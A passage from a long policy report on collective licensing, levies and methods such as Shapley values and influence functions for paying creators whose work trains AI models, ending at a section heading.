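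Any national scheme in the EU also has to work alongside the text and data mining exception. If an illustrator has not opted out of the exception, a developer can already copy her drawings for free, so the extended licence adds nothing. If she has opted out, the developer needs permission, which the extended licence can supply unless she opts out of that as well. The scheme would therefore pay only creators who had opted out of the exception, even though extended licensing is meant to help people who take no action. As Wolters Kluwer points out, the EU would have to amend the 2019 directive to remove this double opt-out. A national licence would also be valid in only one country, and a developer that had already bought some of the works directly could pay for them twice.

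### The cost of a small payment

The leading language models train on trillions of tokens gathered from the public web, according to an article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication. One trillion tokens is roughly the text of seven or eight million novels. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of this text collecting societies represent. Their share is probably high for commercially released music, lower for books and news, and near zero for forum posts, product reviews and personal blogs.

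In a hypothetical scheme for pictures, a developer agrees to pay €20 million a year for two billion images, about the number used to pre-train Stable Diffusion. This works out at one cent per image. Societies represent the owners of a tenth of the images, and the owners of the other 1.8 billion are due €18 million a year. If each of these outside owners has 500 images in the set, there are 3.6 million of them, each due €5 a year. Finding an owner, checking the claim and setting up a bank payment might cost €10. Doing this for every outside owner would cost €36 million, twice what they are due for the first year.

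Much of this cost would arise only once, so the scheme would look better after several years. It would look better still for books, because Anthropic's piracy settlement came to about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and at that price a society can afford some work to trace owners. The size of the dataset is therefore a less serious obstacle than it first appears. Collective licensing becomes impractical when a large number of owners are each due very little.

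### Samuelson's assessment

In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether collective licensing of training data is feasible. She considered ordinary licences, payments set by statute and levies on commercial AI products. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal's collection on law and AI, reports that she found prohibitive transaction costs, along with economic, practical and normative problems that any scheme would have to solve. She thought large publishers might succeed in negotiating training licences. For individual authors, costs are so high that collective licensing is not feasible "without some intervention", according to the introduction. That intervention could be a scheme backed by legislation.

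In *Generative AI*, a conference talk from November 2024, Samuelson (2025) listed several obstacles to licensing. Developers would need permission from nearly everyone who has posted on the internet, often with incomplete information about who owns the work. Many authors signed publishing contracts before anyone contemplated AI training, so it may be unclear whether the author or the publisher can license the work for that use. Outside music, the United States has no collective licensing societies that are large enough. Samuelson doubted that the Copyright Clearance Center held enough rights to license training on the scale developers need.

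She also pointed out that societies do not have the data. A society can give a developer permission to train on a textbook, but the developer still needs a clean digital copy, which the publisher has. This gives developers a practical reason to deal with publishers even when a society offers them a licence.

Two of her objections concern competition. Owners who agree on a common price may need an exemption from American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to fix prices. A duty to buy licences could also protect the largest AI companies from new rivals. She says these companies "would be happy to have the ladder pulled up behind them". Stephens, summarising an earlier article of hers, adds that the established companies have already collected huge amounts of material without paying, so a new charge would fall on start-ups just when they had to catch up.

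Samuelson's main historical example is Google Books. Google scanned millions of library books, and authors and publishers sued. The parties then proposed a settlement under which Google would pay $60 per book and could sell access to every book whose owner had not opted out. A registry would receive 63 per cent of the revenue and pass it to the owners. A court refused to approve the settlement. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for the same purpose, and most responses were negative. These failures show how hard it is to get such a scheme adopted, but they are weaker evidence about its cost, because the registry never had to find the owners.

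In *American Geophysical Union v Texaco*, another case from the same talk, a court held that a company's scientists needed permission to photocopy journal articles because the Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for that. A collecting society can therefore strengthen its legal claim that a licence is needed by offering one. The ruling also gives developers a reason not to sign first, since their signatures could be used as evidence of a working market. However, the judges in the 2025 cases against Anthropic and Meta both refused to count unpaid training fees as a loss.

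### The reply that licensing already works

Kupferschmid (2026) made the rightsholders' case in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, when creators and publishers had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. Kupferschmid's organisation, the Copyright Alliance, is an American group that represents copyright owners. It lists licensing agreements in *AI Licensing* (2025) to show that the market is "robust and expanding". The list is good evidence that developers can buy licences. But it combines direct deals with collective ones, and a contract between two large companies does not show that a collecting society can reach a blogger.

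Some companies have also built models from licensed material. *Dream machine* (2026) gives the examples of Getty Images, which trained an image generator on its own library and pays royalties to contributors, and Stability AI, which has agreements with Universal and Warner for music models, though it acknowledges that what each musician will earn from the Stability deals is not yet settled. In each case the seller already had contracts with the creators and a system for paying them, but nobody has such contracts for the web as a whole.

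Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, present collective licensing as a way to serve both copyright owners and developers. Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump’s AI Training Data Solution* (2025) responds to President Trump's remark that paying for training data is "not doable". It accepts that negotiating with every copyright holder is impossible, but argues that a compulsory pool with standard fees would make those negotiations unnecessary. The law professor Matthew Sag disagrees, arguing that the model of ASCAP, an American music licensing society, cannot work at the scale of the internet.

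The two sides are largely arguing about different material. The supporters have the stronger case for professional books, journals, news and recorded music, because the owners are identifiable, many already belong to a society, and the payments can be large enough to cover the cost of making them. For everything else on the web, the supporters have not answered Samuelson's objection about transaction costs. Stephens concedes most of her objections but predicts that collective licensing will eventually become normal, as it did for older uses. That may happen, but the earlier societies usually served one kind of user and one kind of work. Canada alone has 36 societies, and a developer of a general chatbot would need licences from many.

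### The British licence

CLA now offers what it calls the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training. According to CLA's *AI training licensing for businesses*, customers can use published text to train a model, to fine-tune one (train it further on selected material) or to supply documents for retrieval-augmented generation. Publishers and authors must opt in through Publishers' Licensing Services and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), so the licence doesn't cover everyone whose work CLA licenses for photocopying.

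CLA first aimed to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but the launch took longer than planned. It described the licence as a complement to direct deals. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, later told a UK Parliament committee that those deals tended to be between large developers and large publishers or news organisations. The new licence is for the many other rightsholders who, she said, could not yet enter the market.

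Writers seem willing to license their work collectively. In an ALCS survey reported by The Express Tribune, 81 per cent supported a collective licence if it brought payment and transparency. CLA also cites the government's online consultation, in which 88 per cent of responses favoured requiring a licence in all cases and 3 per cent favoured the plan for an exception with an opt-out. Respondents chose to take part, and creators had good reason to, so the consultation figures are a poor measure of general opinion. They also don't measure developers' demand for a licence. No price, agreement with a developer or payment to authors appears to be public.

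Demand for a collective licence is uncertain because, after the Getty ruling, a developer that trains its model abroad can sell it in the UK without a UK licence. The licence is more useful to a company that trains or fine-tunes models in the UK, or that wants to show its customers it has permission.

### The Nordic societies and EU law

Five Nordic music societies announced joint principles in April 2025. They want separate licences for training, for providing an AI service and for using its output (TONO, *AI music requires collective licensing in three stages*, 2025). In September, the Swedish society Stim introduced what it described as the first collective AI licence for music.

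*Position on licensing of generative AI*, by the collecting society Stim, treats the development and sale of any generative AI model or service as requiring a licence from rightsholders. But the text and data mining exception already permits some of the copying involved, so a society that charged for that part would be selling permission its customer did not need.

In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Still, an adviser at the Finnish finance ministry, raises this doubt about the Nordic societies. The 2014 directive on collecting societies requires them to negotiate in good faith, and the article asks whether offering licences for uses that exceptions already allow is compatible with the directive. It accepts that some questions about AI training remain open, but holds that a developer clearly needs permission to include protected works in its output and clearly needs none for a use plainly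 covered by an exception.

A collecting society can avoid much of this difficulty if its members have validly opted out. The copyright exception then no longer covers commercial training on their works, so the licence gives the developer permission it lacks. The tariff should price training and output separately, and should not charge for works whose owners never opted out. A single fee for "AI use" hides the difference between training and output, and invites the objection that developers are paying for uses the law already permits.

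Collective licensing for AI training "remains rare" in the EU, according to a survey of member states quoted by Wolters Kluwer. Most respondents reported that developers were unwilling to negotiate. NOPA (2026), a Norwegian organisation of composers and lyricists, has asked the European Commission to strengthen the societies' role. Given the survey responses, a stronger role would probably need to include some way of getting developers to negotiate.

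### Licensing terms that a crawler can read

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set licensing terms, including a price, on their own websites. They add the terms to robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to crawlers (programs that collect web pages). Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* lists the options: free use, use with attribution, a subscription, a fee each time a crawler collects a page, or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)* explains that a site can also admit search engines while withholding permission to use its pages for AI training and AI summaries. This helps publishers that depend on search traffic and would lose it by blocking every crawler.

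RSL Collective (2025), the non-profit behind the standard, published the first official version in December 2025 and said that more than 1,500 organisations supported it. The Collective also wants to negotiate for its members. Its representative told news publishers that a developer could replace 100,000 separate deals with one, and that the Collective would pass on the money (WAN-IFRA, *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news*, 2026).

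That depends on developers agreeing to pay, and they can ignore a line in robots.txt. The more promising part of the plan is therefore an arrangement with Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many sites. These companies have agreed to use the standard to check crawlers, and they can refuse to serve a page to a crawler that has no licence. A publisher could then refuse access in practice, whatever a court later decided about fair use. This would not affect pages that developers collected years ago, or copies of an article on other sites.

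Weeks after the launch, iRights.info's *Really Simple Licensing* reported that publishers' support was growing quickly while the AI industry had kept quiet. No developer appears to have announced an agreement with the Collective since. Wolters Kluwer nevertheless sees technical systems of this kind as more promising than new licensing laws, and compares them to online advertising, which handles billions of tiny transactions every day. The comparison shows that small payments can be cheap to process once both sides use the same system. But advertisers joined because they wanted the space, and a developer that already has the pages may not have the same reason to join.

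### Direct deals

AI developers signed more than 79 licences with individual companies between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited by Wolters Kluwer. OpenAI's partners include the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and the German publisher Axel Springer. Google has agreements with Reddit and with the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites press reports from 2024 that put Reddit's data licensing at $203 million and its Google deal at $60 million.

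Reddit's position shows that developers pay for access to a continuous, orderly feed. Its users wrote the posts, but the company can supply them this way because it controls the servers. A novelist whose book is already in a pirate library has a stronger copyright claim than Reddit but much less to sell, because developers can already get the text.

Direct deals can also reduce competition among developers. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies will be able to afford the best archives, and recommends a statutory or collective licence to give others access on standard terms. Samuelson warns of nearly the opposite, that compulsory licensing would protect the incumbents. Which is right depends on how the licence is priced. A large upfront fee keeps small developers out, whether it goes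 to a publisher or a collecting society. A published tariff based on revenue lets a start-up use the same archive as Google and pay according to its sales.

Exclusive deals are worse for competition because rivals can't get the material at any price. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue that the public also loses, because technology companies lock up data through such deals and publishers respond with blocking and lawsuits, leaving less good information open to everyone.

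### Could a society have racing's bargaining position?

No collecting society has power over AI training comparable to Racing NSW's power over betting on its races. A society can refuse a licence, but the developer can use other works, train in another country or argue that it needs no permission.

The first of these escapes depends on how many owners the society represents. An image model might earn its developer €100 million a year with every picture of a certain kind, €99 million with nine-tenths of them and €40 million with one-tenth. If nine rival societies each represented a tenth of the pictures and the last tenth were free to use, one society's refusal would cost the developer €1 million. The developer would therefore pay each society at most €1 million, or €9 million altogether. If the nine merged, a refusal would cost the developer €60 million, so the merged society could demand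 up to that amount, more than six times as much for the same pictures.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends this kind of combination. It proposes that journalists, researchers and creative workers form industry-wide joint ventures and close off the ways AI companies can get the same information without negotiating. The merger corrects the creators' weak bargaining position, but a competition authority would be right to worry about former rivals agreeing on a price. The €60 million reflects what the developer stands to lose, which may be far more than is needed to keep illustrators working.

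In betting law, New South Wales caps fees, and France bans exclusive or discriminatory deals. Stricter rules apply to the American music society ASCAP and its main rival, BMI. Both must license anyone who applies, and a federal court sets the price if the parties cannot agree. The societies take only non-exclusive rights, so a songwriter can still make a separate deal.

Those rules protect customers by taking away the societies' power to refuse, which is the power creators want most. A workable compromise for AI would let a society refuse developers that will not pay the tariff or report what they used, but require it to license any developer that will do both. A tribunal would settle price disputes. The society would have to offer every developer the same terms and base its charges on revenue, so that they did not fall hardest on new companies. The society would still need legislation to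 deal with training abroad.

Membership would also need rules. If large publishers can leave whenever a developer offers them more, the society will be left with the works developers want least and will lose bargaining power. Requiring all rightsholders to license through the society would prevent this, but it would also stop a small press from negotiating a better deal. A writer who objects to AI altogether gains nothing from a society that must license every developer willing to pay, unless she can withdraw her books.

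## Dividing the money among creators

Somebody still has to decide the share of a writer who stays in a collecting society or qualifies for a public fund. AI training has no equivalent of a radio station's record of plays, so the body holding the money needs another measure. It can easily count creators or works. Measuring how much each creator's work contributed to the model's output would come closer to what most people would call fair, but it is much harder.

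### Equal and pro rata shares

An equal split gives each of n creators the same amount:

payment = pot ÷ n

A pro rata split pays in proportion to something the fund can count, such as works supplied:

payment = pot × (creator's works ÷ everyone's works)

Suppose three photographers supply 100, 300 and 600 pictures to a training set, and the pot is €1,000. An equal split pays each of them €333, while a pro rata split pays them €100, €300 and €600.

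Neither rule accounts for quality. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, mainly study how payment affects displacement, but they also compare an equal split with one weighted by how much each creator's content improves the AI. If one creator's work improves it three times as much as another's, the weighted split divides €1,000 between them as €750 and €250, instead of €500 each. A real fund would have to find a way to measure that improvement, which their model takes as given.

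Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, video and music, already runs a pro rata scheme. It has sold datasets for training AI since 2021. It says its Contributor Fund passes on an average of 20 per cent of the revenue from these sales, and that each contributor's share depends on how much of their content was in the datasets sold. At that rate, if a customer paid $1 million for ten million pictures, contributors would share $200,000, or two cents a picture. The company keeps a database of every item it has included in the datasets, but contributors cannot see in their accounts which of their pictures it sold. Since January 2023 they have been able to opt out of future datasets.

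Counting pictures is easy to do and to explain, but it pays a photographer ten times as much for ten near-identical frames as for one. Adobe, which trains its Firefly image generator partly on pictures from its own stock library, also considers demand. Adobe says its September 2026 bonus took account of the works it had considered for training over a year and the number of licences those works sold in the same period. This favours pictures that customers wanted, which are not necessarily useful for training. It also gives contributors a reason to inflate their sales, and Adobe warns that it may cancel the bonus of anyone who does. The company sets the amounts at its own discretion and offers no opt-out. It also counts AI-generated pictures, so some of the money goes to contributors who uploaded them.

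### What Shutterstock's contributors received

The best public evidence on the size of the payments comes from Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION. He asked 58 other photographers what they had received from the fund in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a median payment of 0.69 cents per picture and a median portfolio of 2,112 pictures. A photographer at both medians would have received $14.57 for six months. The photographer with the highest rate in the survey, 3.78 cents per picture, received about $56.

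Kneschke multiplied the median rate by the 615 million pictures in Shutterstock's library and estimated a total payout of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough because the photographers who answered were probably more prolific than most. Their portfolios averaged 6,343 pictures, while Shutterstock's earlier count of more than a million contributors suggests an overall average of about 600 or fewer. At the median rate, 600 pictures would have earned about $4. Shutterstock had not confirmed Kneschke's figures when PetaPixel published them. It later said the fund had paid hundreds of thousands of artists.

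### Measuring contribution with the Shapley value

The number of pictures a photographer supplied is a poor guide to whether those pictures helped the AI make a particular image. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying rightsholders for what their work contributed to the image. It estimates that contribution by comparing the finished model with models trained on fewer rightsholders' work.

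Suppose a customer asks for a lighthouse in the style of an old travel poster and keeps one of the results. A generative model assigns a probability to every picture it could produce, so researchers can ask how likely a different model would have been to produce the same one. If a model trained without the posters would almost never have produced it, the posters were important. Wang and colleagues measure the worth of a set of rightsholders, S, as

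v(S) = log₂ (p_S ÷ p_0)

where p_S is the probability that a model trained on the work of everyone in S would produce the chosen picture, and p_0 is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain work. With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the probability adds one unit, or bit. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition: if one collection makes the picture 8 times as likely and another makes it 4 times as likely again, they are worth 3 bits and 2 bits, and together they are worth 5.

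The next step is to divide that total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such problems in 1953. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. For n rightsholders, the Shapley value of rightsholder i is

φ_i = sum over every set S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

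where s is the number of rightsholders in S, and s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i then adds. Each rightsholder's share of the money is its own Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with any negative value set to zero.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these four conditions. The payments add up to the total value. Two contributors who always add the same amount get the same payment. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. If the total combines two separate sources of value, each contributor's payment is the sum of what they would get from each source.

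### A calculation for three rightsholders

In the lighthouse example, agencies A and B own almost identical collections of lighthouse photographs, and C owns the travel posters. Training on A's photographs makes the chosen picture 8 times as likely as under the public-domain model. B's photographs have the same effect, but using both collections makes the picture no more likely than using one. Adding C's posters makes the picture 4 times as likely, whether or not A's or B's photographs are also used.

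A and B are therefore worth 3 bits each alone and 3 bits together. C is worth 2 bits alone and 5 bits with either or both agencies. The three rightsholders can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

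Out of €100, A and B receive €30 each and C receives €40.

A simpler method, called leave-one-out, removes each rightsholder in turn from the full set and measures the loss. Removing either A or B causes no loss, because the other's photographs do the same job. C would therefore take the whole €100, even though the model needed lighthouse photographs from one of them. Duplicate material is common in training data, so this is a serious defect, and Wang and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

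But creators can also use duplication to cheat the Shapley method, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If A registers a second copy of its photographs under another name, three identical collections share the 3 bits and each gets one. A then collects two of the five bits, or €40, and B's payment falls to €20. A fund would have to detect copies before it calculated payments.

The method can also divide the income between rightsholders and the developer. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as another contributor, without whom nobody else's work has any value. In the lighthouse example, the developer would get 60 per cent of the revenue, C would get 20 per cent, and A and B would get 10 per cent each. The developer's share is this large because A and B can replace each other. If m photographers owned interchangeable pictures and no other creators contributed, the developer's share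 would be m/(m + 1). With 1,000 such photographers it would keep 99.9 per cent. The Shapley value therefore reproduces the weak bargaining position that leads many creators to ask for legislation. A government that wants to improve that position would have to set the total paid to creators separately and use the Shapley value only to divide it among them.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on pictures and text. For art, they trained a model on a large collection of paintings that left out Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They then trained further versions on different combinations of the four painters' work. For a picture in the style of one painter, the method gave that painter the largest share. When they asked for a mixture of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, it credited the painters whose styles appeared in the result.

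The text experiment used a small language model and five collections: medical abstracts, medical papers, Wikipedia, computer code and proceedings of the European Parliament. For a medical abstract about how the spine moves during walking, medical abstracts scored highest and medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive score, and the parliamentary proceedings had a negative score.

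The rankings are sensible, but the researchers chose groups that were easy to tell apart. A fund would have to distinguish between thousands of crime novelists. The experiments also do not test whether creators ranked in the right order would be paid the right amounts.

Another test showed a weakness in dividing by the total. The researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos from models whose four rightsholders were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The four received nearly equal shares, though none had supplied the requested logos. Wang and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against paying one owner too much. But the formula pays out all the money even when nobody contributed much, so four owners would share the income from a logo none had helped to make. A fund could instead hold back money when the total contribution was very small.

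### Why the calculation grows so quickly

Finding the value of every set of rightsholders requires training a model on each set. Each additional rightsholder doubles the number of sets, because every existing set can either include the new one or leave it out. Three rightsholders require 8 models, including the public-domain one. Ten require 1,024, and twenty require more than a million. If each of Canada's 36 collecting societies counted as a single rightsholder, an exact calculation would need about 69 billion models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a study of how to trace unwanted model behaviour to its source, describes such retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

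A fund can save some of this work by testing only a sample of the orders in which rightsholders could join, and by estimating monthly payments from a small proportion of customers' requests. Wang and colleagues still expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough material to make a clear difference. They warn that payments for very small collections would be tiny and might depend on chance variations in training.

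A newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates each contribution during a single training run, so the developer does not have to retrain the model. *GRASP* (2026) describes it as one of several advances that make attribution scores practical to calculate for large models. The estimates are specific to that run, so they do not directly show what a different model would have produced.

### Tracing influence in a finished model

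Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training text, without training a new model. They rely on gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on a given text. The basic formula is

influence = (gradient for the output) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training text)

where H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Two texts score highly together if the same adjustments to the weights help the model predict both. In a toy model with two weights and no correction for curvature, suppose the output's gradient is (2, 1), text A's is (3, 0) and text B's is (0, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3, so A would earn twice as much.

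Large models have billions of weights, so the full calculation is impossible and researchers use approximations. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes one that needs much less computation per query. After some preparation, it can score an output with only two ordinary runs of the model, which matters to a developer that answers millions of questions a day.

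Attribution is easier when an AI system looks up sources to answer a question, because the developer knows which pages it used. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) calculates Shapley shares for these pages without testing every combination. It values each part of an answer by the best source available for it, then divides that value among the sources. If page A covers a point fully and scores 1, while page B covers it partly and scores 0.4, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. On three sets of test questions, the method was about as accurate as an exact calculation, and it used up to nine times less computing than earlier methods of the same accuracy. A news publisher could therefore be paid for its contribution to retrieved answers long before anyone can calculate its contribution to training.

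### How reliable the tracing is

Fast scoring is of little use if it credits the wrong works. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores credit the right ones by training pairs of language models. One model in each pair was trained on all the text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The researchers kept the cases that only the first model got right, so they knew which sentences should receive the credit.

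The results varied greatly with what was tested. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential texts contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was 30 per cent, while an ordinary word search found the right texts every time. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent in one collection and 26 per cent in Wikipedia.

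Some of the apparent errors were reasonable. A model may learn that Paris is the capital of France partly from sentences that mention only Paris, and in the Wikipedia test about two-thirds of the top texts mentioned only half of the fact. But the method also ranked fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." highly. If payments followed these rankings, the owner of a list of datelines could earn more than a historian who explained how the city became a capital.

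Sometimes there may be no particular text to pay for. Researchers removed from the training data the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one half. Accuracy on facts the original data had covered fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8 per cent. A model trained on the remaining text could still get many answers right from indirect evidence or by guessing well.

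All these models were small, the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens, while the leading models are trained on trillions. Results from larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 per cent of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could make compensation unfair.

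*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make. A law would therefore have to name the method or let an independent body choose it. Even that might not be enough. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution-based payment can reward developers for paying authors less.

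### Royalties or a fixed fee

An unreliable score makes a creator's income unpredictable as well as inaccurate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, therefore let the quality of the measurement decide how a music platform pays. Their contract combines a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue attributed to a creator's whole catalogue. They set the royalty rate at

royalty rate = I ÷ α

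with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. I measures how well the attribution score tracks the catalogue's true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect score. α measures how much the creator dislikes an uncertain income. For a creator with an α of 2, a fairly good score of 0.8 gives a royalty rate of 40 per cent, and a poor score of 0.1 gives 5 per cent. The fixed fee makes up the rest of what the creator needs to take part.

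The formula assumes that somebody wants payments to follow contributions. In the same model, a platform interested only in profit would always choose a fixed fee, because it would have to compensate creators for the extra risk of a royalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested attribution on 22 catalogues of recorded music and 100 catalogues of melodies and harmonies, comparing each catalogue's score with the effect of removing it. Two methods could rank the creators in much the same order and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which would be disastrous if royalties were based on them. For 6 of the 22 recorded catalogues, one method's scores moved in the opposite direction from the true contribution. The researchers concluded that a fixed fee was currently better for nearly all the creators.

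That conclusion suits the existing schemes. Shutterstock's rule is crude, but a photographer can understand it, and an auditor could check it against the company's database. Until tracing improves, contribution-based royalties are most defensible for retrieved pages and perhaps for a few very large, distinctive catalogues.

### Paying without tracing

A public fund can avoid the measurement problem by paying for something other than influence on a model, as public lending schemes for authors already do. Australia's scheme pays according to the estimated number of copies of a book in public libraries. Britain's scheme pays according to loans, which it estimates from a sample of libraries, and limits what any one author can receive. Authors register their own books, so the fund does not have to search for them.

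An AI fund on the British pattern could pay

payment = pot × (author's loans ÷ all loans), up to a cap

Suppose three authors have 100,000, 9,000 and 1,000 loans and the pot is €11,000. Without a cap, they receive €10,000, €900 and €100. With a cap of €6,000 per author, the most popular author receives €6,000 and the other two receive €4,500 and €500. The cap moves money from people who probably already earn a good living from books to people who probably do not. It would be hard to do the same with a licence fee for the use of property, because the most popular author would object that the fund was giving away her money.

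Library loans measure readers' interest in a book, and that interest may have little to do with AI. A translator who has lost half her commissions to a chatbot, for example, may have no books in her own name. A fund meant to compensate creators for work lost to AI, like the one proposed for Australia, would need other measures for translators, illustrators and composers, such as their recent income from creative work.

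The betting levy goes further and funds particular purposes. Most of it becomes prize money, which depends on where a horse finishes, and some pays for veterinary research. The HBLB does not work out how much betting each horse attracted, though it could do so much more accurately than an AI fund could work out each creator's contribution, because bookmakers record the stakes on every runner. But if the levy were divided according to stakes, the owner of a heavily backed horse would get the same payment whether it won or lost. Prizes give owners a reason to try to win, and research helps horses whose owners never receive a prize.

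In the arts, the equivalent would be spending on commissions, awards, training and archives. This is a reasonable use of a levy meant to keep new work coming, but it does little for a novelist who wants payment because a developer copied her book. It also gives power to whoever chooses the recipients. In racing, the law limits that power by setting the purposes the money can be used for, and it could do the same for a cultural fund.

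A scheme can combine the two approaches. The Dutch Council for Culture, which advises the government, proposed a levy in June 2026 on generative AI providers operating in the Netherlands. The money would go through collecting societies to both creators and the wider cultural sector, according to *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The division between them would matter a great deal. If €9 million of a €10 million fund went to 90,000 creators, each would get €100. The remaining €1 million could pay for 50 grants of €20,000, each enough to support someone's work for several months.

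### Authors, publishers and record labels

Any of these rules can set a fair payment for a book and still leave its author with nothing, because a publisher may own the rights. *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, an October 2026 paper by Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examines this problem. Rijo (2026) describes her argument in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

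Izyumenko accepts that it seems fair for creators to share in the value that AI companies get from their work. She objects to the assumption that stronger copyright will achieve this, because publishers, record labels and studios often hold the rights and receive the licence fees. The European Parliament said in March 2026 that widespread infringement by AI companies violated creators' fundamental rights. The international covenant that recognises a right to benefit from creative work gives that right to the author. Izyumenko argues that a payment system justified by that right can still leave creators "with little or nothing".

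The author's share of a licence fee depends on the contract:

author's payment = fee × (1 − society's costs) × author's contractual share

If a developer pays €1,000 for a book and the collecting society keeps 15 per cent, €850 remains. An author whose contract gives her a quarter of licensing income receives €212.50, while one who had already sold all her rights for a single payment receives nothing.

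Izyumenko considers two main remedies: a general AI levy for culture, and a right to payment that creators would keep even after transferring their copyright. Rijo reports that she finds a weakness in each. The levy would not necessarily pay the people whose work the developer used. The right to payment would reach them, but somebody would have to identify them and set the rate. Publishers might also respond by offering smaller advances, so authors could lose part of what they gained.

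Christophe Geiger, another law professor, proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with a statutory scheme under which AI companies would pay authors directly. According to *The AI Remuneration Debate*, he thinks the present system fails because authors have a weak bargaining position against publishers and producers. European countries already have copyright exceptions that require payment, and Infojustice notes that the income is sometimes split equally between authors and producers. Jacques and Flynn also argue for paying human authors. They point out that copyright is built around people, since the author is normally the first owner and the length of protection depends on the author's life.

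Publishers have a good case for a share too. They pay advances before a book earns anything, edit and promote it, and take the loss if it fails. If AI answers replace sales of a textbook, its publisher loses income along with its author. Paying authors alone could leave publishers with less money for new books. A fixed split pays both for their contributions, provided authors cannot sign their half away. Otherwise, a publisher could demand the author's half as a condition of the next contract.

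### What one creator might receive

Shutterstock's accounts give a plausible basis for estimating a typical payment. The company earned $203.3 million from data, distribution and services in 2025 (Shutterstock, 2026). At the average royalty of 20 per cent, contributors would have shared at most $40.7 million, and probably less, because the category includes services other than training licences. Divided equally among a million contributors, the maximum is about $41 each for the year.

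Under the company's pro rata rule, the typical contributor would get less than the average because a few people own very large portfolios. In Kneschke's survey, the median portfolio was a third the size of the average. If that held for all contributors, the typical payment would be about $14. The table also shows payments if contributors received half the revenue, as under a 50/50 split between authors and producers, and if a whole year were like the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, revenue from the category fell 47 per cent to $21.0 million, although Shutterstock attributes some variation to the timing of deliveries.

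| Annual revenue | Contributors' share | Equal payment | Typical pro rata payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $203.3 million | 20% | $41 | $14 |
| $203.3 million | 50% | $102 | $34 |
| $84 million | 20% | $17 | $6 |

Based on the 2025 revenue, a photographer with a typical portfolio would get $41 from an equal split at 20 per cent, compared with $34 from a pro rata split at 50 per cent. Shutterstock can pay such small sums because it already has its contributors' account details, but a new fund could spend most of a $14 payment on finding and registering the photographer.

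## Testing whether payment helps creators: models and field evidence

A payment of $14 a year is unlikely to make a photographer take more pictures. A larger payment might, but it could also change what a platform charges for her work and how much it needs her to sell. Economists have modeled these effects, and others have measured how creators and readers behaved once AI arrived. No study appears to have compared creators paid for AI training with similar creators who were not, so the case for payment still depends heavily on the models.

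### A platform that sells both pictures and AI

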